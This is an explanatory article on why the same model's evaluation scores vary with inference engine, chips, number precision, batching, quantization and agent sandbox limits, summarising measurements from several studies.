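# Reporting the inference engine, hardware, precision and batching behind AI evaluation scores

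## Why the same model can give different answers on different machines

A developer releases a large language model as a file of numbers (the weights) and a description of how to combine them. To test the model, an evaluator has to choose the software that runs it, the chips, the number format for the arithmetic, and how many questions to process at once. These choices make up the serving configuration. Evaluation reports usually describe other things, such as the test questions, the wording of the prompt and the scoring rule. Two evaluators who agree on all of those and use the same weights can still get different answers if their serving configurations differ, and occasionally the answers differ enough to change the score.

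The usual cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different setups round at different points. Understanding how this leads to a different answer requires some background on how a model produces text.

### From weights to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, gives the toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: looking up the order has a logit of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Token *i* has probability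 exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is its logit and *T* is a setting called temperature. At *T* = 1, the four probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent.

A sampling decoder then draws a token at random according to the shares, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here the order lookup. Evaluators usually ask for greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so the software treats 0 as an instruction to use greedy decoding. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer text. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 such steps, each depending on every token chosen before it.

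The program that runs this loop is the inference engine. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) defines it as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model and generate completions, and counts 200 such programs in January 2026. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes how vLLM handles a request. The engine splits the prompt into tokens, puts the request in a queue, and then repeats three stages. First, a scheduler selects the requests to advance. Next, the chips run the model over them, which is called the forward pass, and the engine picks a token for each request from the resulting logits. Last, the engine turns the new tokens back into text and checks whether any answer has ended.

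Much of the rest of an engine exists to save work. The engine keeps a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, so each new token needs only a small extra computation. When many prompts open with the same text, as test questions with shared instructions do, prefix caching lets the engine reuse the stored results for that text. The engine may also process a long prompt in chunks. In theory, none of these shortcuts changes the answer.

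### Why the order of a sum matters

Most of a forward pass consists of adding up long lists of products. On a computer, the order of the additions can change the total, because a floating-point number holds a limited number of digits and each addition rounds its result to fit.

BF16 is a common format for running language models. It has 16 bits, of which 7 hold the fractional part, or mantissa. Between 256 and 512 that leaves room for the even whole numbers only, so BF16 has no way of writing 257. Now add three numbers, 256, 1 and 1, in two ways:

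- (256 + 1) + 1. The first sum, 257, lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule sends a halfway case to the neighbour whose last bit is zero, which is 256. The second addition goes the same way, and the answer is 256.
- 256 + (1 + 1). The bracket gives 2, which BF16 holds exactly. The answer is 258.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The size of the difference depends on the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, which shrinks as the mantissa gets more bits.

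| Format | Mantissa bits | Gap from 256 to 512 | Gap from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 2 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.0156 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00003 | 0.000002 |

FP16 gets 258 both ways in the example, but it fails the same way once the large number is 2,048. FP32 is much more precise but still not exact. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two small sums bit by bit. The total of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order of addition in both FP32 and BF16, while the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on it only in BF16. Engines and chips often keep the running total in a wider format than the inputs, so a real computation usually loses only the last bit or two rather than whole units as in the first example.

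### Engine, hardware, precision and batching

An engine does its arithmetic through kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, and different engines use different kernels. Pape and colleagues attribute differences between engines' outputs to either default settings or numerical drift. Ollama, for example, added an extra start-of-text token to the front of prompts that the experimenters had already fully formatted, and it applied a penalty for repeated words that they had not requested. An evaluator who knows about such defaults can undo them. Numerical drift comes with the optimisations themselves. For instance, llama.cpp and Ollama keep intermediate sums in FP32 even when the model is in FP16, so they round differently from an engine that uses FP16 throughout.

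The same inference engine can run on different hardware, so naming the engine doesn't identify the chip. PyTorch's *vLLM* page lists NVIDIA and AMD graphics chips (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Intel processors as platforms for that engine. Chips also differ in how they add numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) found by experiment that the matrix units in NVIDIA's Ampere generation multiply FP16 numbers with extra internal precision, add the products in groups, cut off low-order bits to align the terms, and round to the output format only at the end. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) tabulates such features for eleven GPUs, including the alignment bits and the final rounding rule.

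The number of chips also matters, because a large model must be split across several. Under tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting it, each chip holds a slice of the large matrices and the chips then combine their partial results. Going from two chips to four changes how the sums are grouped. Yuan and colleagues saw token probabilities vary more on four GPUs than on two. An engine can instead split the model by layers, which keeps each sum on a single chip, so a report that gives the number of GPUs but not the splitting method is incomplete.

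Precision covers several settings, because the weights, the activations (the intermediate values passed from layer to layer), the KV cache and the running sums can each have a different number format. Yuan and colleagues built a scheme called LayerCast that stores weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. A report that said only "BF16" could describe either LayerCast or an ordinary BF16 run, though the two behave very differently. The released file does not settle the precision either. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, point out that the same checkpoint may run in BF16 on one server and FP16 on another because of a library default. Quantization lowers precision further by using fewer bits per number than the original release did, for example with the 8-bit format FP8.

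Batching means processing several requests together on one device, which uses the chip far more efficiently than processing them one at a time. In continuous batching, the group changes from step to step as old requests finish and new ones arrive. Mathematically, a request's answer does not depend on the others in its batch, but the way a kernel splits up a sum depends on the shape of the whole operation, including the batch size. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole row of numbers. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel divides each row among several cores and then adds their partial sums. The same request therefore produces different last bits when processed alone than in a large batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

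### From a last bit to a different answer

Nearly all of these rounding differences have no visible effect. If the top logit leads by 5, an error in the third decimal place does not change which token ranks first. Such an error can change the ranking when the top two logits are almost equal.

Du and colleagues measured the gap between the top two logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens, when a change in precision altered the output. They ran TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used greedy decoding on identical hardware, once in BF16 and once in FP16, and the two runs produced different text for 59 of the problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the gap was exactly zero at the step where the texts diverged. In matched cases where the two formats agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. The rounding error that built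 up inside the model did not predict at which steps the two versions would choose different tokens.

BF16 creates exact ties between tokens by rounding nearby logits to the same value. Suppose two tokens have true logits of 20.03 and 20.05. BF16 values in that range are 0.125 apart, so both logits round to 20 and the engine has to break the tie. PyTorch, which many engines are built on, picks the token with the lower vocabulary number, which may well be the one with the lower true logit. FP16 stores the logits as 20.03125 and 20.046875, so the engine picks the second token.

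Yuan and colleagues report two BF16 runs of the same question that agreed up to a certain token. At that token, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the second gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The ratio between the first run's two probabilities is almost exactly *e* to the power 0.125. The logits therefore appear to have differed by one BF16 step in the first run and by practically nothing in the second, though the paper does not report them.

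Once one token differs, each run continues from different text, so the model can set up the problem differently and make different mistakes. Of the 59 TinyLlama pairs, 24 ended at different lengths, by as much as 236 tokens. Reasoning models are more likely to diverge because they write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two leading tokens in such models often have almost the same probability. Sometimes the final answer changes as well. With Qwen2.5-3B, a somewhat larger model than TinyLlama, Du and colleagues found that 19 per cent of GSM8K problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the two formats.

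### What temperature 0 and a fixed seed control

Temperature 0 removes only the random draw. The logits still contain rounding that depends on the machine, and greedy decoding picks the largest logit even if it is largest by one bit.

A seed fixes the pseudo-random numbers that a sampling decoder draws. Greedy decoding draws none, so the seed doesn't affect it. With sampling, the same seed repeats the draws, but the probabilities that the decoder compares them with can still differ between machines. In the support-agent example, the decoder selects the order lookup when the draw is below about 0.637. A draw of 0.2 selects it on any machine. A draw within a rounding error of 0.637 can select the lookup on one machine and the escalation on another, and the texts then diverge as they do under greedy decoding.

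Programmers have stronger tools than seeds, such as a PyTorch setting that forces deterministic versions of its operations. When Du and colleagues turned it on, repeated runs within one number format became identical to the last bit, but the BF16 outputs still differed from the FP16 outputs.

### A thousand identical requests

The best-known demonstration of this is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

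All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences came later. When the lab replaced the standard kernels with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

The lab argues that in language models such results come mostly from kernels that lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests the engine processes with it. Many people had instead blamed GPU parallelism, in which thousands of threads run at once and add their numbers in whatever order they finish. But the lab says that the forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first, and when it multiplied the same two matrices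 on a GPU 1,000 times, it got the same bits every time. In another test, it multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows containing that row by the same matrix. The two results for the row differed by up to 1,669, which is smaller than it looks because the inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000 and single products could reach a million. Each result was repeatable at its own batch size. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, which is effectively random to any one user.

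Caching can similarly change how a kernel groups tokens, which may change the last bit of the result. In an example from the same post, a kernel processes text in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are already in the cache when 48 new ones arrive. If the kernel processes the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it processed all 128 together, it would need four.

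What evaluators should report depends on which explanation is right. If batch size, chip and software version determine the order of addition, evaluators can record or control the cause. If thread timing determines it, no description of the setup could specify the order. The passage the lab quotes as an example of the older, thread-timing theory comes from Yuan and colleagues, but their measurements fit the newer explanation just as well, since they varied batch size, GPU type and GPU count. Thread timing can still affect results in some engines. Pape and colleagues found that the engine LMDeploy broke exact ties by a parallel search with no fixed winner. This happens when the engine picks the token, after the forward pass, so it does not contradict the lab's account, but evaluators cannot assume that every engine will give the same output each time, even with the batch held fixed.

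The lab's kernels stop other requests in the batch from changing the answer on a given chip with given software, but the lab notes that another GPU or PyTorch version may return a different value. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the SGLang engine that builds on the same work but runs more slowly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to get the same results across GPU generations as well, using kernels whose order of addition depends only on the shape of the problem.

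### Identical text, the same items, or the same average

Whether the 80 distinct answers about Feynman are a problem depends on what needs to be reproduced. A grader asking where he was born would mark both "Queens" and "New York City" correct, since Queens is in New York City. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on evaluation and serving, distinguishes bitwise, task-level and statistical reproducibility and argues that an evaluator should state before the run which level is needed. A reader of a published score may similarly want the identical text, the same questions right and wrong, or only the same average within a stated margin.

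Disclosure helps least when someone needs identical text, such as an investigator replaying a particular conversation or a programmer hunting for a bug. Verma's list of fields for exact replay includes the hash of the weights, driver versions, cache state and the other requests in the batch, and he says these controls are necessary but don't guarantee it. In his first test with Qwen3-8B, batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts gave the same completion as the prompt run alone, but a batch of 8 diverged at token 58. When he repeated the sweep five times, the model produced the same completion every time, so reporting "batch size 8" would not have let anyone recover the divergent text. With batch-invariant kernels, the other requests in the batch no longer affect the output and can be left off the list, but the engine version, chip and precision stay on it.

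The second wish, getting the same items right and wrong, matters when readers care about individual results, such as which hacking tasks a model completed or which questions separate two models with close scores. This is much easier than producing identical text. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2 per cent of problems, yet the programs had the same test outcome for 97.6 per cent. It is harder than matching an average, though. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions with prefix caching off and then on. The text changed on 46.9 per cent of questions, but average accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point, because 1.5 per cent of questions went from right to wrong and about 1.4 per cent went the other way. A description of the serving configuration lets someone else rerun the test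 under nearly the same conditions, but they can check whether the same items came out right and wrong only if the original results are published question by question.

Most readers of a benchmark table want a rerun to give the same average within a margin, and disclosure can provide most of what they need. A second evaluator needs to know the engine and its version, the chips, the precision and the batching policy closely enough to set up a comparable run, but doesn't need to reconstruct the exact batch at each token. The evaluator also needs to know how far apart two valid runs may fall. That margin includes both the variation between repeated runs on one setup and any steady difference between engines. Repeated runs on one setup can't reveal the second, so Pape and colleagues ask researchers to report the two separately. Suppose a report gives 71 per cent, plus or minus 1, and a rerun elsewhere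 gives 68. If the margin came from repeats on a single machine and the report does not name the engine, nobody can tell whether the second evaluator has found an error or used different software.

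## How much each setting can change a score

Whether different software could explain a three-point gap between two evaluators' scores depends on the setting that differed, the model and the number of questions in the test. Several teams have measured such effects by changing one or a few settings while keeping the weights and prompts fixed. The two most prominent results, a 16.6-point difference between inference engines and a 9 per cent variation between hardware setups, both come from one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Most of the other measured effects are below five points, and many are below one.

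### Changing only the engine

Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face transformers as the reference. Every run used one NVIDIA H100 GPU, FP16 and greedy decoding, and processed one request at a time so that batching could not affect the result. They formatted the prompts themselves instead of leaving this to each engine, and averaged twelve runs with different seeds.

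The four tests were GSM8K (1,319 problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). This table shows the spread in points across the six engines (the highest score minus the lowest).

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
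| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

Six of the twenty spreads are under one point, and the median is 3.3 points. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model scored 78.47 per cent on transformers and 61.87 per cent on Ollama, while the scores of the three Qwen3 models barely changed between engines. The GPQA spreads look large partly because the test is short. Each question is worth half a point, so the 4.08-point spread for Qwen3 4B amounts to eight questions. The gap between the best and worst of six engines is also usually larger than the gap between two engines picked at random.

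These differences rarely changed the ranking of the five models, whose scores were mostly far apart. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and test, the models ranked in the same order as on transformers. In the other, two models with close scores swapped places. Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model on GPQA by 35.86 to 33.33 per cent on transformers, but lost by one question on LMDeploy, 35.35 to 35.86 per cent. No engine gave the best scores throughout, so an evaluator can't correct for the engine by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

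Individual answers changed more than the averages did. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer on Ollama than on transformers for 27.37 per cent of the questions, or about 360 of them, but the difference in score was equivalent to only about 220 questions. On the rest, a wrong answer became a different wrong answer, or a gain on one question cancelled a loss on another. The length of the model's reasoning also changed, and its GPQA answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama.

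The engine also affected results on JailbreakBench, a safety test that measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while nearly all attacks on Llama 3.1 8B failed on every engine. Pape and colleagues did not trace the cause of the 8.9-point difference, which could be rounding or simply a default setting.

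### Engine defaults and numerical drift

Pape and colleagues looked for the causes of the score differences on GSM8K and GPQA by rerunning three of the models with engine features turned off one at a time. The biggest changes came from defaults that altered the prompt or the choice of tokens.

Removing the start-of-text token that Ollama added to prompts raised the GSM8K score by 8.34 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.35 points for the DeepSeek model. LMDeploy also added one for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the score by 4.70 points. Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1 can easily hurt mathematical reasoning because the model has to repeat the same numbers and symbols. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points for the DeepSeek model and 1.67 points for Llama.

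Neither default lowered Qwen3 4B's score on average. Its prompt format has no start token, and its score was the same with and without the penalty. On GPQA, the two defaults lowered scores by at most 4.55 and 2.02 points, less than on GSM8K.

These defaults account for nearly all of the headline spread of 16.60 points. The experimenters never applied both corrections to Ollama at once, so their results do not show what it would have scored with both. If Ollama is left out and LMDeploy is given the 78.24 per cent it scored without the extra token, the five remaining engines score between 78.24 and 78.47 per cent on GSM8K, a spread of 0.23 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, just leaving out Ollama reduces the spread from 10.24 points to about 0.7.

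What remains is numerical drift. Pape and colleagues examined three sources of it:

- **Prefix caching.** Turning it off changed GSM8K scores by about a point at most. On GPQA it usually changed them by a point or less, but the DeepSeek model gained 3.54 points on Ollama.
- **CUDA graphs.** An engine can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it as a unit, which saves time. Turning this off changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points and GSM8K scores by no more than 0.15.
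- **Tie-breaking.** Making LMDeploy break exact ties the way PyTorch does lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points. In the other five comparisons the change was half a point or less.

A change of 3.54 points on GPQA is equivalent to seven questions. These optimisations raised some scores and lowered others, whereas the defaults only lowered them. The effects of the optimisations can still add up to a noticeable gap on a short test. Qwen3 30B scored 45.45 per cent on GPQA with transformers and 40.15 per cent with vLLM. The two defaults can't explain this gap because neither engine had them. Scores also varied across the twelve vLLM runs, with a standard deviation of 1.44 points, although all of them used greedy decoding.

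Engines may also load different weight files for the same model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares engines on three models of about one billion parameters. Ollama downloaded an FP16 version in a different file format from its own registry, while the other engines used the same FP16 weights from Hugging Face, so the weights were not identical. A report that lists only the model name and "FP16" would omit this difference.

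Defaults and drift call for different kinds of disclosure. If an evaluator reports the exact prompt tokens and penalties, others can match them on another engine. Drift comes from the engine's code, so others can reproduce it only by using the same engine and version, and then only approximately.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to the largest models. Pape and colleagues limit their results to the 4B to 30B range, and the two models with the largest spreads had 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scores for the 30B models varied much less on GSM8K, but those models also scored above 91 per cent, so fewer of their answers were in doubt.

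### Precision, chips and batch size

Yuan and colleagues kept the engine, vLLM, fixed and varied the hardware, batch size and precision. Their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, was published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They tested twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each setup in BF16, FP16 and FP32 with greedy decoding. The four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two were reasoning models.

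The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve setups, in points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
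| | MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The first number in the table, the "up to 9%" variation, comes from the paper's abstract. Readers could mistake it for the gap between the best and worst setups, which was larger. Across the six A100 setups for which the paper lists individual scores, the model in BF16 solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, or 36.7 to 53.3 per cent. That range of almost 17 points is a difference of five problems. On MATH500, the same setups scored between 85.4 and 88.6 per cent.

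The 9,000-token difference in response length reported in the abstract is also a standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues calculated it for each AIME problem across the twelve setups, then averaged over the problems. For the two models that do not write out long reasoning, the figures were 211 and 119 tokens. Naming the setup is therefore even more important when a paper claims to have made a reasoning model more concise than when it reports only accuracy.

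FP32 removed most of the variation. On the A100s, the DeepSeek-Qwen model solved 13 of the 30 problems in all six FP32 setups. The team's LayerCast scheme, which also computes in FP32, gave the same score each time. FP32 did not raise the scores, and the six BF16 scores averaged slightly higher. Across the twelve setups, the output text still varied for 5.8 per cent of the MATH500 problems in FP32, compared with 99.6 per cent in BF16. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, and LayerCast uses about a third less memory than full FP32.

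Yuan and colleagues could not tell which of the three hardware settings affects scores most. Token probabilities tended to be less stable with small batches than with large ones, and on A100s than on L40S chips, but they found no clear pattern in accuracy. Using more GPUs made the probabilities less stable on L40S chips but often more stable on A100s.

Pape and colleagues also tested the effects of chip and batch size separately, though only in FP16 and on GSM8K. They repeated the engine comparison on NVIDIA L40 GPUs with Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek-Qwen model. The spread between engines for the DeepSeek model rose slightly, to 17.2 points, because Ollama's defaults lower the score on any chip. Within each engine, moving from the H100 to the L40 changed the score by at most one point and typically by about 0.2. Raising the batch size from one to four, on the four engines that support it,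 changed scores by at most about half a point.

Averaging over sampled answers also reduces the variation between setups. Yuan and colleagues ran the DeepSeek-Qwen model on AIME'24 in BF16 on the six A100 setups. The standard deviation between setups was 5.4 points for one greedy run, 1.7 for an average of 16 runs sampled at temperature 0.7, and 0.4 for an average of 64. At 64 runs, FP32 did no better than BF16, so most of the remaining variation was probably sampling noise. But averaging does not remove a consistent difference between setups. When Pape and colleagues switched to temperature 0.7, the gaps between engines on GSM8K stayed nearly the same.

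FP16 has a different weakness, which is that calculations overflow when they exceed its largest number, 65,504. When Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B in FP16 for *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, some logits were not finite numbers on two of the three tests, and they had to rerun the model in FP32. Someone who missed such a failure could report a meaningless score, so a change of precision partway through an evaluation belongs in the report.

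### Changed text and changed scores

A setting that changes most of the text may leave the score almost untouched. Verma measured the two separately for several options within vLLM.

The attention backend, the set of kernels that relates each token to the ones before it, can change a model's answers. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K questions with two widely used backends, FlashAttention and FlashInfer. With answers of up to 512 tokens, switching the backend changed the text of 55 per cent of the answers. Repeating the test on the same backend changed less than 1 per cent, so the switch was responsible. In shorter tests with a 256-token limit, the switch changed 39 per cent of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 43 per cent from Mistral-7B.

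Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 per cent with FlashAttention and 92.6 per cent with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions. Verma did not repeat this comparison on other questions and does not conclude that either backend is better. His results still justify recording the backend, since vLLM may choose it automatically.

He had more data on prefix caching, with five sets of 200 GSM8K questions for each of three models. The Qwen3-8B result is described earlier. For the other two models, caching changed the output text for 43 per cent of questions with Llama-3.1-8B and 34 per cent with Qwen3.5-9B. Llama's average score rose by 0.9 points, well within the variation between the five sets, and Qwen3.5's did not change. In each of the three models, between 1 and 2 per cent of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or larger share went from wrong to right.

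Verma also tested batching in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding error could in principle send a token to a different expert, which would change the calculation much more than a change in the last bit does. He ran one prompt in five different batches and counted the distinct answers. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B first produced four, and the ordinary Qwen3-8B produced two. When he repeated the test five times, those counts fell to two and one, and an ordinary 14B model also produced two. Another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 3.8.

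This is weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to batching. The models differ in size and design, and Verma did not record which experts the tokens went to or measure whether scores changed. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, so better evidence would be useful.

Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026) studied how such options interact in *Attention to Detail*. They tested every combination of attention kernel, prefix caching and chunked prefill (processing a long prompt in pieces) on five models and five tasks, for a total of 9,000 runs. They mainly wanted to measure energy use and speed, and were surprised to find that the options could also affect accuracy. The effects depended on the model and the task, and no combination was best for every model and task.

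The same pattern appears in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes instead of writing one token at a time. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*. When the precision or the GPU changed, overall accuracy on three multiple-choice tests varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points or less, but individual answers still changed. LLaDA answered D to one science question in INT8 and C in BF16 and FP16. Both answers were wrong, so the score stayed the same. Code scores varied more, with a standard deviation between GPUs of 2.2 points for LLaDA on the 164 HumanEval programming problems.

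Some choices outside the serving configuration change scores much more. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B outputs using three different rules for extracting the final answer, and the GSM8K score ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 per cent. Two evaluators whose scores differ by tens of points should compare their scoring code before their hardware.

### Quantization

Quantization changes the stored numbers, so it may reduce accuracy. With 8 bits the loss is usually small. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares FP8 with BF16 at three model sizes. With FP8, the 375B model stayed within 0.7 points of its BF16 score on every benchmark, the 32B model matched its BF16 average, and the 7B model lost 1.2 points on average. The tests used short prompts, and the models' developers caution that the results do not establish accuracy on the longest texts the models accept.

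*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) gives results for Clef-flash, a 9B model, on ten tests. FP8 lowered scores by at most one point compared with the reference. The 4-bit format NVFP4 lowered the score by 4.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.6) on one round of ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. It lowered the score by 1.2 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and had almost no effect on two tests of sorting customer requests into categories. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, lowered the score on the same round of ANLI by only 1.7 points, so reporting only the number of bits is not enough.

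*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares five models in FP16, INT8 and INT4 on four medical accuracy tests. INT8 caused a negligible loss of accuracy throughout, while INT4 caused a substantial loss that depended on the model.

Losses of a few points are hard to tell from noise when the evaluator runs each version of a model once. Verma compared the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit version made with the AWQ method. The 4-bit version scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower on HumanEval, a loss of five problems out of 164. A 4-bit AWQ version of Mistral-7B scored 2.6 to 4.9 points higher than the original on the same three tests. Verma attributes these gains to noise, and the HumanEval loss may be partly noise too.

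Quantization had little effect on how often the model refused or redirected harmful requests in one developer's tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the rate as 88.9 per cent in BF16, 89.7 in FP8 and 88.5 in NVFP4. The FP8 version kept 99.93 per cent of the median benchmark score and the NVFP4 version 98.98 per cent. The FP8 version also used an FP8 cache and the NVFP4 version a BF16 cache, so the versions differed in more than their weights. A report that says only "FP8" or "4-bit" could leave the cache format unspecified.

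### Slow serving and small sandboxes

An agent works on a task over many steps, running programs and reading their output, often under a time limit. If the model responds slowly, the agent may run out of time on a task it could otherwise have finished. The engine's speed can therefore change the score even if the engine doesn't affect which tokens the model chooses.

On the H100, with one request at a time, Pape and colleagues measured 12 tokens per second for Qwen3 30B on transformers and 137 on SGLang. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens per task would need a little over a minute on SGLang and almost 14 minutes on transformers, so with a ten-minute limit it would fail every such task on transformers.

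A single default setting can cause much of the speed difference between two inference engines. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, sent agent-like requests to older versions of vLLM and SGLang on a 24 GB NVIDIA L4 GPU. The median wait for the first token was up to 64 times longer on vLLM. SGLang turned chunked prefill on because of the GPU's small memory, while vLLM left it off because of the configured text length. Matching this setting removed 30 to 67 per cent of the gap, depending on the workload. The experiment measured only speed, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent would fail because of the slower responses.

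Anthropic measured how scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, changed when it varied the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent runs its programs) rather than the inference engine. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports that the company kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from a strict limit at the task's stated allowance to no limit. It and learn-anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* both report that the score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest (p < 0.01).

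Under the strictest setting, 5.8 per cent of runs hit infrastructure errors. ZenML explains that this setting treated the stated allowance as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard maximum, which left no room for brief spikes. The error rate fell as the company raised the maximum to three times the allowance.

Two ordinary runs of an agent test can also differ by up to about six points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was selected. An evaluator who sees such a gap once cannot tell whether the sandbox caused it. Recording how many tasks ended in a timeout or an infrastructure error would help, because those failures are weak evidence about the model.

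The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method when they set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the length limit. The new limits reduce the effect of slow machines on the score, but a sufficiently slow engine could still exceed them.

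### Largest and typical effects

The table gives effects in percentage points. "Typical" is the median change, where it can be calculated from the experiments. SD is the standard deviation across setups.

| Setting changed | Largest measured effect | Typical effect | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, with its defaults | 16.60 (GSM8K) | 3.3 | Five models, 4B to 30B |
| Repetition penalty (Ollama) | 11.67 (GSM8K) | 1.6 | Three models, 4B to 8B |
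| Added start token (Ollama, LMDeploy) | 8.34 (GSM8K) | 4.6 | Two models, 7B and 8B |
| Prefix caching | 3.54 (GPQA) | 0.5 | Three models, 4B to 8B |
| Tie-breaking (LMDeploy) | 3.54 (GPQA) | Under 0.5 | Three models, 4B to 8B |
| CUDA graphs | 1.52 (GPQA) | 0.1 | Three models, 4B to 8B |
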